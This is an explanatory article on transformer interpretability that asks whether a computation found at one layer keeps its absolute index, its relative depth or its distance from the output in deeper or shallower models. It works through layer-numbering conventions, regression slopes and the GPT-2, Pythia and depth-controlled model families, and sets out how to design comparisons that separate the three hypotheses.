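# Absolute layer, relative depth or distance from the output: how to tell where a computation sits in a deep network

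## What it means to say that a computation happens at a layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Most of the computation takes place in a stack of blocks, also called layers, which share one design but each have their own learned weights. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and the largest, GPT-2 XL, has 48.

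Researchers in interpretability, the study of what deep networks compute internally, often report where in a network a computation happens. They might say that a model recalls a fact "at layer 20", "two thirds of the way through", or "in the last layers". These descriptions can all refer to the same place in one network, but they give different predictions for a network with a different number of blocks. Someone who has found a useful layer in one model will want to know which prediction to trust in the next.

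### Blocks and the residual stream

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding. In GPT-2 XL this vector has 1,600 numbers, and it keeps that width through every block. In each block, the attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward sublayer (also called an MLP or FFN) works on each position separately. Each sublayer adds its result to the incoming vector rather than overwriting it. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream.

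Write h(k) for that vector after k blocks. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the update in this form:

h(k+1) = h(k) + a(k+1) + m(k+1)

Here a and m are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward sublayers of block k+1, and h(0) is the embedding. If the model has L blocks, then h(L) is the embedding plus everything the blocks added. The model rescales h(L), a step known as the final normalisation, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 this produces 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, which a softmax converts into probabilities.

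### Three coordinates for one place

The number k runs from 0, at the embedding, to L, just before the final normalisation. The relative depth is k/L, and the distance from the output is L − k, the number of blocks still to come. In a model with 32 blocks, such as Pythia 6.9B, the point just after the twentieth block has k = 20, a relative depth of 0.625 and a distance from the output of 12.

In an experiment that changes a state inside the network, the distance from the output is the number of blocks that still run after the change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) overwrite a state at layer k and let the remaining L − k blocks run as normal. In the 32-block example, twelve blocks would process the changed state.

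No experiment on this one network can show which coordinate the computation follows. With L fixed at 32, each value of k corresponds to exactly one value of k/L and one value of L − k, so the three hypotheses make identical predictions, and more prompts or a better probe will not help. The predictions differ only when L changes. In a 48-block model, the computation would be at k = 20 if it keeps its index, k = 30 if it keeps its relative depth, and k = 36 if it keeps its distance from the output.

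A model can have more parameters than another without having more layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists 32 blocks for both Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B, and 24 for both Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B. Comparing the two models in either pair therefore can't help distinguish between the three hypotheses, which are absolute layer, relative depth and distance from the output. The GPT-2 models are better suited to this because their depths differ, at 12, 24, 36 and 48 blocks.

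### Four things "at layer k" can mean

Before asking how a computation moves between networks, one has to say what counts as finding it. There are at least four candidates:

- Someone can read the information from the state at layer k. The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from the activations of one layer.
- Layer k writes the information, meaning that its attention or feed-forward output puts it into the residual stream.
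- The model's output depends causally on the state at layer k. The usual test is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures the change in output.
- The prediction stops changing after layer k. The usual instrument is a lens, which turns an intermediate vector into token scores with the model's own final normalisation and unembedding, in some versions after a trained correction.

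Even a simple factual question can involve steps that happen at different layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks, one solved example about the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. They read the last position at every layer with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. For the first several layers, neither "Poland" nor "Warsaw" rose in the distribution. Then "Poland" became the top token, and it was still on top at layer 18. The feed-forward sublayer of layer 19 added a vector that changed the top token to "Warsaw", which stayed on top through the remaining layers.

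That is good evidence about writing, and the follow-up experiment strengthens it. Merullo and colleagues inserted the same kind of vector into a run on a nonsense text that only primed the model to repeat "China", and "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all the countries the effect was weaker, with the correct capital ranked first in 21.3% of cases. They also had to replace several feed-forward outputs at once, and found that layers 18 to 23 worked well, so even the writing probably takes more than one layer.

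The trace leaves out everything that happens at other positions. Geva and colleagues studied factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, a 28-block model, and found that the representation of the last token of the subject's name comes to encode related words over successive blocks. Early feed-forward sublayers add most of these words. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward sublayers in GPT-2 XL cut the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88%, while switching off attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%. Later attention sublayers then move the specific answer to the last position. So a probe on the token "Poland" might well recover "Warsaw" long before layer 19, while the last position still shows no sign of it.

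Testing for causal dependence can place a computation at yet another layer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored individual clean states to see which ones raised it again. Restoring one state at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. States in the last layers at the prompt's last token were also influential. Rescaling 15 out of 48 is not enough to find the matching layer in a 24-block model, because that would assume the relative-depth hypothesis.

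Four careful people could each report a different layer for the Warsaw prompt. In the table, only the 19 is a measurement. The other three numbers are invented, though they follow the order we would expect from the experiments above.

| Claim | What the researcher does | Layer reported, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is readable | Trains a probe on the state at "Poland" | 6 |
| The output depends on the state | Patches the state at "Poland" and looks for the largest effect | 10 |
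| The layer writes the answer | Finds the sublayer whose output turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" | 19 |
| The prediction has stopped changing | Waits until the probability of "Warsaw" is close to its final value | 22 |

The answer in the last row depends on the strict criterion. If "stopped changing" refers only to the top token, the answer is layer 19 again, because the write and the switch are the same event. The order may also differ between models. In Geva and colleagues' English models, information from the rest of the prompt reaches the last token before information about the subject. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that several multilingual models do not strictly follow this order.

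Information other than facts about capitals can also be readable at a layer before the model's prediction has settled. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences ("the river bank", "the robbed bank"). Accuracy peaked in the middle of the network, where the logit lens still showed a widely spread distribution over next tokens. A study that located "word meaning" with a probe and another that located it with a lens would therefore report different layers for the same network. If the first had used a shallow model and the second a deep one, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of depth.

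Changing a fact by editing one layer does not show that the fact was stored there, because edits at other layers can also work. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, rewrites a fact by changing one feed-forward matrix. Hase and colleagues tried ROME at nine layers of GPT-J, and the edits scored above 96% on average at every one of them except the last. After they accounted for the choice of layer, the location that causal tracing (the noise-and-restore procedure) gave for each fact explained only another 0.1% of the variance in edit success.

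A computation may not belong to a single layer. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) argues that the "best layer" for reading a concept is only the peak of a process that extends over many layers, and often found more than one peak across 35 models. Some methods also make the location less precise. Hase and colleagues restored five adjacent layers at a time by default, so their "layer 6" refers to layers 4 to 8.

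### How people count layers

Two papers can make the same claim about the same model, use the same method, and still report different layer numbers. The most common reason is that some people number the blocks from one and others from zero. *interpreting GPT* labels the 48 blocks of GPT-2 XL from 0 to 47. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) describes edits to layers "43 to 48(out of 48)" of the same model, counting from one.

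Published layer numbers for ROME often differ by one, almost certainly because the same blocks are counted from zero in some places and from one in others. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues say that they edit layer 18, but *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) cites them for layer 17. For GPT-J, Hase and colleagues give the default as layer 6, while *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) says that the released code edits layer 5. The range of layers for editing many facts in GPT-J is likewise 4 to 9 in one account and 3 to 8 in another. It isn't safe to assume that a paper uses one convention throughout. The appendix in which Meng and colleagues name layer 18 also selects a "layer 0" for fine-tuning feed-forward weights, which exists only if the count starts from zero.

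Software such as Hugging Face's Transformers library includes the embedding in the list of hidden states, so a 12-block GPT-2 returns 13 states, as a user's forum question, *Last layer hidden state*, explains. Entry 0 is the embedding and entry 12 is the state after the last block, so a state's entry number equals k. If blocks are numbered from zero, the state after block i has k = i + 1. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it. In such a model, the last entry may not be the raw h(L), and applying the final normalisation to it would normalise it twice.

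A state's index can also refer to either the block it enters or the block it leaves. Merullo and colleagues use both conventions. In their description of the method, vector i enters the feed-forward sublayer of layer i and comes out as vector i + 1, but in the Warsaw example vector 19 is the output of layer 19. It is also unclear whether they number blocks from zero or from one. A range of 18 to 23 in a 24-block model suggests they start at zero. In that case "layer 19" is the twentieth block, and the state after it has k = 20 and four blocks to go. If they start at one, that state has k = 19 and five blocks to go.

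Finally, some measurements fall inside a block. In GPT-2, the feed-forward sublayer takes the stream as input after attention has added its output, and Merullo and colleagues use that intermediate state to show that "Poland" remains after the attention step of layer 19. Counting sublayers gives a 24-block model 48 steps. This barely changes relative depth, but "the last two layers" now means one block. In GPT-J and the Pythia models, the two sublayers run in parallel from the same input, so there is no corresponding intermediate state to measure.

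The effect of an off-by-one error in block numbering depends on the coordinate. In a 32-block model, the error shifts relative depth by 1/32, or about 0.03, which would affect few claims of the form "two thirds of the way through". It shifts the distance from the output by a whole block, which is half the distance for a computation reported to be two blocks from the end. Suppose one study counts from one and places an event at the output of block 22 of 24, and another counts from zero and places it at the output of block 46 of 48. The first event is two blocks from the end, but the second is only one, because block 46 is the forty-seventh. A reader who missed the difference in numbering would place both events two blocks from the end and see a perfect match for the output-distance hypothesis. Correcting the error moves the second event's relative depth only from 0.958 to 0.979. Claims about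 a fixed index are also sensitive to this error near the start of the network, where it can confuse the first block with the second.

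## Stating the three hypotheses as predictions and choosing models that separate them

Once the layer counts are consistent, each hypothesis becomes a claim about how k changes when L changes. All three claims are straight lines, so one equation covers them:

k = a + bL

The slope b is the number of blocks by which the computation moves when the network gains one block. The intercept a is a fixed number of blocks, and it can be negative. For a computation at k = 16 in a 24-block model, the three lines are:

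| Hypothesis | Slope b | Intercept a | Line for this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed index | 0 | the layer itself | k = 16 |
| Relative depth | a fraction between 0 and 1 | 0 | k = (2/3)L |
| Output distance | 1 | minus the number of blocks still to come | k = L − 8 |

To test the hypotheses, a researcher measures k for the same computation in several models with different L and fits a line. Only the slope and intercept can distinguish relative depth from output distance. A strong correlation between k and L does not favor relative depth, because the correlation would be just as strong under the output-distance hypothesis.

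### Slopes in between

The fit may well give a slope between 0 and 1 with an intercept that isn't zero. One simple arrangement would produce this. Suppose the first s blocks do the same opening work in every network, the last e blocks do the same closing work, and only the middle stretches when the network gets deeper. A computation that sits a fraction m of the way through the middle is then at

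k = s + m(L − s − e)

which is a line with slope m and intercept s − m(s + e).

If every network in a family has an opening of 4 blocks and a closing of 8, only the middle grows with L. A computation at the start of the middle stays at k = 4, as the fixed-index hypothesis predicts, and one at the end of the middle is always at k = L − 8, as the output-distance hypothesis predicts. A computation halfway through the middle is at k = L/2 − 2. A third of the way through, the intercept cancels and the position is exactly k = L/3, so the computation appears to follow pure relative depth even though the opening and closing have fixed lengths.

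So a good fit for one computation can't support a general claim that computations keep their relative depth. Supporting that claim requires several computations at different places in the network. If the whole network stretches, all their intercepts should be near zero. If only the middle stretches, the intercepts should fall from s to −e as the slopes rise from 0 to 1. Noise can produce a similar pattern, because an overestimate of the slope comes with an underestimate of the intercept.

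Averaging over prompts can also create an intermediate slope. If the computation stays at the same layer index on half of the prompts and at the same distance from the output on the other half, the average location has a slope of 0.5, even though no individual prompt has that slope. A slope below 0 or above 1 would fit none of the three hypotheses and would most likely mean that the models differ in something besides depth.

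Unlike a direct comparison of layer numbers, the slope isn't affected by a consistent miscount. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 25 layers for Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 blocks, and seems to count the embedding as a layer. Henry leaves the embedding out and numbers the first block's output 0, so "layer 10" of the same model is k = 11. Either convention changes only the intercept if the researcher uses it for every model, but mixing them changes the slope. If the layer number is off by one in one of two models with depths L1 and L2, the slope is off by 1/(L2 − L1). That is about 0.03 for models with 6 and 36 blocks, but 0.25 for models with 8 and 12.

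### How far apart the predictions are

Suppose a computation sits at a fraction r of a model with L1 blocks, so that k = rL1. In a model with L2 blocks, it should be at:

- rL1 if it keeps its index
- rL2 if it keeps its relative depth
- L2 − (1 − r)L1 if it keeps its distance from the output

The fixed-index and relative-depth predictions differ by r(L2 − L1) blocks, and the relative-depth and output-distance predictions differ by (1 − r)(L2 − L1) blocks. The table gives these differences for going from a 30-block model to a 90-block one.

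| r | Layer, of 30 | Fixed index, of 90 | Relative depth, of 90 | Output distance, of 90 | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 63 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| 2/3 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 27 | 81 | 87 | 6 |

A computation near the middle of the network is the best target for testing all three hypotheses at once, because the relative-depth prediction there is equally far from the other two. The fixed-index and relative-depth predictions are close together for an early computation, even when the second model is three times as deep, and the relative-depth and output-distance predictions are close together for a late one. An early or late computation can still easily rule out one hypothesis. At r = 0.1, for example, the output-distance prediction is 54 blocks away from the nearest other prediction.

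The "Warsaw" step from Merullo and colleagues is a late computation. If it is at k = 20 in the 24-block GPT-2 Medium, then in the 48-block GPT-2 XL it should be at k = 20 if absolute layer is what matters, 40 if relative depth is, or 44 if distance from the output is. It is easy to tell 20 from 40 but would be hard to tell 40 from 44, since Merullo and colleagues had to replace the outputs of several layers at once to get a strong effect.

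Sometimes a hypothesis predicts a layer that a shallower model doesn't have. Meng and colleagues found their strongest effect at the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, 33 blocks before the output. GPT-2 Medium has only 24 blocks, so if a similar effect appears there, the output-distance hypothesis is wrong for that effect, whatever its exact layer. This test works only if the smaller model carries out the same computation, and it might get the answer in another way or not at all.

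When models differ little in depth, even a clear result can fit all three hypotheses. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models with 2, 4, 8 and 12 blocks many times from different random starting weights. They measured how closely the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) matched between runs. In the 8- and 12-block models, the least stable layer was at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.8. In one 8-block model it was layer 5. The matching position in a 12-block model would be layer 5 by absolute layer, 7.5 by relative depth, or 9 by distance from the output. These are relative depths of 0.42, 0.63 and 0.75, all within the reported range.

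Bali and colleagues also conclude that a head's role depends more on its relative position than on the absolute number of layers. They base this on a map that places heads with similar activations close together and colours them by relative depth. Heads in the first block have both a low layer index k and a low relative depth, so colouring the same map by k might show clusters too. A fair test would compare maps coloured by k, by k/L and by L − k.

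### Planning a comparison

The formulas lead to a procedure for choosing models:

1. Locate the computation in one model, and estimate the error of that location in blocks.
2. Work out r, then the smaller gap for each candidate second model. Keep the models where this gap is several times the error.
3. Add models with depths in between. A line always fits two depths exactly, so it takes a third to show that the relation isn't a line.
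4. Write down the predicted layer for each hypothesis in each model, along with the rule for picking the layer.
5. Repeat the measurement on resampled prompts and, if possible, on copies of the model trained from different random seeds.

The error in step 1 matters more than it seems to, because the relative-depth prediction scales it up. In the last row of the table, reading k = 28 instead of 27 moves the relative-depth prediction from 81 to 84, but the output-distance prediction only from 87 to 88. An error of one block in the 30-block model therefore shrinks the gap between the two predictions by a third, from six blocks to four.

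Measuring only some of the layers adds to the error. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs* samples five layers per model, spaced roughly a sixth of the depth apart. These are layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 in Pythia 1.4B, and layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 in Pythia 12B. In the larger model, a peak between two sampled layers can be up to three blocks from the nearest one, and a peak at the last layer is six blocks away. Because the sampled layers are at about the same fractions of depth in each model, the measured peaks will also tend to line up in relative depth whenever the real differences are smaller than the spacing between samples. It is better to measure every layer when locating a computation.

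The span of depths and the number of models together determine how well the slope can be known. If locations scatter around the line by about σ blocks from model to model, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √Σ(Lᵢ − L̄)²

where L̄ is the mean depth. The denominator is 28.1 for the eight main Pythia models and 26.8 for the four GPT-2 models, whose depths are evenly spaced from 12 to 48. With a scatter of two blocks, the 95% interval would be about ±0.17 for Pythia and ±0.32 for GPT-2. GPT-2's is wider mainly because four points give a poor estimate of the scatter itself. An interval of ±0.17 is enough to tell a slope of 2/3 from both 0 and 1. It isn't enough to tell 0.9 from 1, so for a late computation even the Pythia models would probably leave relative depth and output distance unresolved.

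### What else changes when depth changes

The calculation above assumes that the models differ only in depth, which is rarely true of published model families. Anything else that changes with depth can also move a computation, and the regression slope will include that movement.

Width is the most common problem. A wider block can probably do more computation, so a deep, wide model may need fewer blocks for the same early steps than a deep, narrow one. That would lower the slope towards the value the fixed-index hypothesis predicts. Parameter count usually rises with depth as well, and larger models tend to predict text better, so a computation's location may shift because the model is more capable rather than because it has more blocks.

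Training data can differ even within a single study. Bali and colleagues trained their 12-block models on 9 billion tokens of one web corpus and the shallower ones on 2 billion tokens of another. A difference between their 8- and 12-block models could come from either depth or data.

Models with different tokenizers split the same text differently. If a city's name is one token in one model and three in another, the second model may need extra early blocks to assemble the name. Using prompts whose key words are single tokens in every model reduces this problem.

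Distilled models are a poor choice. In distillation, a smaller "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and some methods also train the student's internal states to match the teacher's at chosen layers. If training matches the student's layer 3 to the teacher's layer 6, its layer 4 to layer 8 and so on, the student will fit the relative-depth hypothesis because its designers chose that matching.

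Blocks can differ between architectures. A GPT-2 block runs its two sublayers in sequence, while a Pythia block runs them in parallel, so fitting one slope to both families would mean counting two different kinds of block as the same unit.

Some differences between models are due to model family. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) removed concepts from the residual stream of 29 models and found that the intervention overshot near the end of the 12-block GPT-2. The same thing happened in GPT-2 Medium, which is twice as deep, so Henry attributes the effect to the GPT-2 family rather than to small depth.

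An earlier version of the same paper reported a difference between two types of attention. Among 23 models, 11 of 13 with standard multi-head attention gave better results at a later layer than at the concept's peak, compared with 2 of 7 with grouped-query attention (in which several query heads share keys and values). With 29 models, the counts were 13 of 17 and 6 of 9, so the difference was no longer clear. The change came partly from remeasuring three models. A difference between families can therefore look convincing with twenty models and fade when models are added or remeasured.

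### The Pythia models as a test

The Pythia models avoid several of these problems. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight model sizes, each trained on about 300 billion tokens of the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer, batch size and block design. The eight sizes have only six different depths, because two of the depths each occur twice. The table gives the predictions for a computation at k = 16 in the 24-block models.

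| Blocks | Models | Width | Fixed index | Relative depth | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70M | 512 | impossible | 4 | impossible |
| 12 | 160M | 768 | impossible | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 1B | 2,048 | 16 | 10.7 | 8 |
| 24 | 410M and 1.4B | 1,024 and 2,048 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 32 | 2.8B and 6.9B | 2,560 and 4,096 | 16 | 21.3 | 24 |
| 36 | 12B | 5,120 | 16 | 24 | 28 |

Ordering the models by size would put them in the wrong order for this purpose, because the 1B model has 16 blocks and the 410M model has 24, although the 1B model has more than two and a half times as many parameters outside the embeddings. This pair is useful because it is the only step up in size where depth falls. If the computation moves from k = 16 in the 410M model to around k = 10 in the 1B model, a general tendency for larger models to perform computations in later layers can't explain the shift. But the 1B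 model is also twice as wide, so width could still explain the earlier layer.

For that reason the 1B and 1.4B models make the better pair. Both have a width of 2,048, and their depths are 16 and 24. However, the 1.4B model has 16 attention heads per block instead of 8, and its learning rate is a third lower. The two depths are also close together. A computation at k = 8 in the 1B model should be at k = 8, 12 or 16 in the 1.4B model, depending on the hypothesis, so the measurement has to be accurate to within about one block.

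The two pairs of models with equal depth can't separate the three hypotheses, but any difference in k within a pair must come from width, training or noise. If the computation moves by three blocks between the 2.8B and 6.9B models, a three-block gap between predictions elsewhere in the family is too small to interpret.

One could also add width to the regression, but depth and the logarithm of width have a correlation of about 0.89 across the eight models, which makes their effects hard to separate. With the same two-block scatter, the interval on the depth slope would grow from ±0.17 to about ±0.40, so a slope of 2/3 would be compatible with 1. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry similarly concluded that the Pythia ladder was too weak to separate the effect of architecture from that of scale.

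The saved checkpoints help control for differences in capability. Biderman and colleagues released 154 checkpoints for each model, from the start of training to the end. A researcher can compare the small model at the end of training with an earlier checkpoint of the large one that predicted text equally well.

### Changing depth at a fixed parameter count

*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) examines whether deeper models are better at interpreting new combinations of familiar words and structures. Adding blocks also adds parameters, so Petty and colleagues trained their own models and made each feed-forward sublayer narrower to compensate.

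The parameter count of such a model is roughly

N = L(A + βf) + E

Here f is the inner width of the feed-forward sublayer, βf is the number of parameters in that sublayer, A is the number in the attention sublayer, and E is the number in the embedding and unembedding. To keep N fixed while L grows, f has to shrink. Doubling the depth more than halves f, because each new block adds a full-sized attention sublayer. In the 134-million-parameter class, the 8-block model has f = 3,584 and the 16-block model has f = 1,280. The width of the residual stream and the size of the attention sublayers stay the same within a class.

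The models fall into three classes, with 41 million, 134 million and 374 million parameters. Those in the smallest class have from 1 to 7 blocks, and those in the other two have from 1 to 32. All of them were trained on about 131 billion tokens of web text and then fine-tuned on four tasks that test new combinations.

Deeper models generally did better, but most of the gain came from adding the first few blocks. On COGS, where models turn sentences into logical formulas, accuracy in the 134M class rose from 19.4% with one block to 65.5% with two, 71.1% with four and 75.7% with 32. To check whether depth helped only by making the models better at predicting text, Petty and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning from checkpoints with equal prediction error. On COGS, the deeper models still did better, up to about six blocks.

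These results don't show where a computation sits. Accuracy could stay flat beyond six blocks because the extra blocks did nothing useful or because the same work had spread over all of them. But the design is well suited to a study of location. The models with 374 million parameters include versions with 8, 16 and 32 blocks. A computation at k = 4 in the 8-block model should be at k = 4, 16 or 28 in the 32-block model, depending on the hypothesis, so neighbouring predictions are 12 blocks apart. Petty and colleagues released no checkpoints, so someone would have to train the models again.

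The depth of such models is limited because prediction began to get worse once f fell below the width of the residual stream. In the 134M class, f falls below that width between 16 and 21 blocks and is only 128 at 32 blocks. The 374M class is the safer choice because its f stays above that width even at 32 blocks.

Fixing the parameter count also introduces a bias. Each block in a deeper model has a smaller feed-forward sublayer, so a step that needs a certain amount of feed-forward computation may take more blocks. Factual recall could be such a step, since Geva and colleagues found that much of the information about the subject comes from early feed-forward sublayers. As L grows, the computation would then spread over more blocks and would seem to keep its relative depth because each block is weaker.

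Unless its layers share weights, a deeper model must either have more parameters or use smaller blocks. Petty and colleagues mention repeating one block with the same weights L times, which fixes both the block size and the total parameter count but prevents different layers from learning different computations. The most convincing result would probably be the same slope in a family with identically sized blocks and in a family with a fixed total parameter count, since the two designs have different weaknesses. Both require training networks for the purpose, as *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) did at several depths.

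### Fixing the rules and estimating the error

A layer-by-layer curve often has several peaks, and the choice between them can decide the result. In work on concept allocation zones, Henry predicted that concepts would appear in a consistent order of relative depth across models. Henry scored each model's order against the average order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. When Henry located each concept at the peak with the highest combined score, the median tau across 29 models was 0.05. Using the tallest peak instead gave a median of 0.43 with the same models, activations and seven concepts.

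Henry reported the less favourable figure as the main result because the paper had settled on the combined score as its definition. Henry had posted seven predictions on a personal website in April 2026, before the full analysis, but not in an independent registry. The paper's own analysis supported none of them. Without the advance statement, a reader would have had little reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.43. For a study of depth, the advance statement should give the rule for picking the layer, the predicted layer in each model, the models to include, and how a model that lacks the computation will be treated.

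The rule should also be able to produce any slope. *Geometric Evolution Maps* always extends a concept's last region to the final layer, which fixes where 493 of its 1,091 regions end. Plotting the ends of those 493 regions against L would give a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of 0, whatever the models had learned.

Resampling the prompts shows how much a location depends on the particular examples, but it doesn't add models. A thousand prompts run through eight Pythia models still give eight points for the slope, because all the prompts run through one model share its depth, its width and the chance effects of its training. Henry treats concepts the same way in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, running the main significance test on 29 rates, one per model, rather than 493 combinations of concept and model.

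Training the same model with different seeds shows how much of a computation's location is accidental. In the runs by Bali and colleagues, heads in middle layers were the least similar between seeds, and their closest match in another run was often in a neighbouring layer. This suggests that accidental variation in location is largest in the middle of the network, which is also where the three hypotheses are easiest to separate. The residual stream was much more stable, so a location measured there may vary less than the location of a particular head.

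*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, as well as 160M runs that change only the starting weights or only the order of the data. The paper reports that linguistic information developed in much the same way across seeds, but its probes read a learned mixture of all the layers, so this doesn't show that the information was at the same layer each time. Two of the ten 410M runs had sudden spikes in training loss and unusual accuracy, and a study should decide in advance whether to include them.

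The main limitation of these seeds is depth, because the 410M model has only 24 blocks. The models with 32 and 36 blocks each have one standard run and one run on text with the duplicates removed, so a difference between the two could come from either the data or chance. Putting error bars on the deepest Pythia models therefore requires assuming that locations vary between seeds about as much in them as in the shallower ones. That assumption is probably too optimistic, because Bali and colleagues found that heads matched less well between runs as their models got deeper.

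## Reasons to expect each hypothesis and what the size of layer updates shows

Each hypothesis about where a computation sits follows from an idea of what extra layers are for. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) describes three such ideas and tests them on language models. In compositional assembly, each layer builds on the results of the one below. In procedural assembly, layers take small steps along a smooth path. In ensemble averaging, many layers make similar contributions and their errors partly cancel. Compositional assembly leads to the fixed-index hypothesis, and procedural assembly leads to the relative-depth hypothesis. The output-distance hypothesis needs a separate argument, based on the unembedding.

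### New layers on top of old ones

Suppose a network assembles words in one block, phrases in the next and the meaning of a clause in the one after. Each step needs the result of the one before. If a 12-block and a 48-block network both take each step as early as they can, phrases appear at the same block number k in both, and the deeper network has 36 extra blocks for more abstract work.

The assumption that steps happen "as early as they can" is doubtful. Training rewards a correct final prediction regardless of which block performs each step, so a deep network with more blocks than it needs could assemble phrases at block 2 or at block 20. The dependence between steps only sets a minimum for k.

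Compositional assembly also predicts that easy tokens need fewer layers. Their states should stop changing early, while the states of harder tokens keep changing.

### Finer steps along the same path

In procedural assembly, a block works like one step of a numerical simulation:

h(s + 1/L) = h(s) + f(s)/L

Here s is the relative depth and f(s) is the direction the state is moving at that point. With 10 blocks, each step covers a tenth of the path, so the state reaches s = 0.3 after 3 blocks. With 40 blocks, it gets there after 12. Anything that happens at a given point on the path therefore happens at the same k/L in both networks.

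The path doesn't have to be smooth for the total change along it to depend on relative depth. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (Bordelon, Noci and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that multiply each block's output by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks. Before training, the weights are random, so the outputs of different blocks point in nearly unrelated directions and their squared lengths add up. If each scaled output has a squared length of 1/L, the squared length of the sum over k blocks is about k/L, which is the relative depth. Training then changes each block's output by about 1/L in a consistent direction, so the total change over k blocks also depends on k/L.

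As width and depth both go to infinity, the value of a typical neuron becomes

h(τ) = h(0) + B(τ) + ∫₀^τ v(u) du

where τ = k/L, v is the learned push, and B is Brownian motion, the jagged curve that a random walk approaches as its steps become smaller and more numerous. Neighbouring steps of B are unrelated to each other, but every point on the path still has a definite relative depth.

Bordelon and colleagues tested this on simple linear networks and found that the size of the state, plotted against τ, converged to the predicted curve. The infinite-depth formula was accurate at around 100 layers. Language models do not closely match these conditions. Standard transformers leave out the 1/√L factor, the deepest Pythia model has only 36 blocks, and the experiments used image networks. The derivation is also rigorous by the standards of physics, but it is not a formal proof.

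### Work tied to the two ends

The unembedding takes only h(L) as input. If the middle layers hold information in a form that the unembedding can't use, some blocks near the end have to convert it. If that conversion takes three blocks, there is no obvious reason it would take more after blocks are added to the middle, so it would still start three blocks from the output. The step that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" a few blocks before the end of GPT-2 Medium could be part of such a conversion.

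The same reasoning applies at the start of the network. The embedding gives each token a vector with no information about neighbouring tokens, so the first few blocks may have a fixed task, which would stay at the same layer numbers in networks of different depths.

This argument leaves open how many blocks the conversion needs. A deeper network might spread the same conversion over more blocks, since training shapes the last blocks and the unembedding together.

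### Many layers doing similar work

The idea of ensemble averaging comes from image recognition research. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) pointed out in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that information can pass through any block or skip it, so a network with n blocks contains 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block leaves half of these paths intact.

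Veit and colleagues tested this on a trained network with 54 blocks. Deleting almost any single block made no noticeable difference, though deleting one that reduces the image's resolution did modest damage. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. When they deleted more blocks, or swapped random pairs of them, the error rose smoothly. More than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 of the 54 blocks, and most of the training signal comes through even shorter paths.

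An expansion by Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, shows where the order of the blocks comes in. If each block adds λF(z) to its input z, the output of n blocks is

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + …

The second sum runs over pairs in which block i comes before block j, and F′ⱼ measures how block j responds to a small change in its input. The first sum is the same whatever order the blocks are in, so order first matters in the pair terms. A network with 54 blocks has 1,431 of these. Swapping two neighbouring blocks changes only one of them, while reversing the whole network changes them all. So a block's exact position among similar neighbours may matter little even if the broad order of the network matters a lot.

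If ensemble averaging spreads a computation over M similar blocks, searching for the single most important block will give an unstable answer. A cumulative measurement can still behave regularly. If each block supplies 1/M of the total, the running sum reaches 60% after 0.6M blocks, so the emergence layer keeps the same relative position within the group as M changes. Ensemble averaging and procedural assembly therefore predict much the same slope for this kind of measurement.

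### How far each layer turns the state

Liu and colleagues ran about two million tokens of web text through the Pythia models. For every token, they measured the angle between the state before a block and the state after it. A block that leaves the direction unchanged gives 0°, and one that replaces the state with an unrelated one gives about 90°.

In Pythia 410M, which has 24 blocks, the first and last blocks turned the state by close to 90°, while most of the blocks in between turned it by around 26° each. The states of about 0.4% of tokens almost stopped changing partway through, as compositional assembly predicts for easy tokens. But the ones that Liu and colleagues inspected were the first tokens of their documents, and being first doesn't mean a token is easy.

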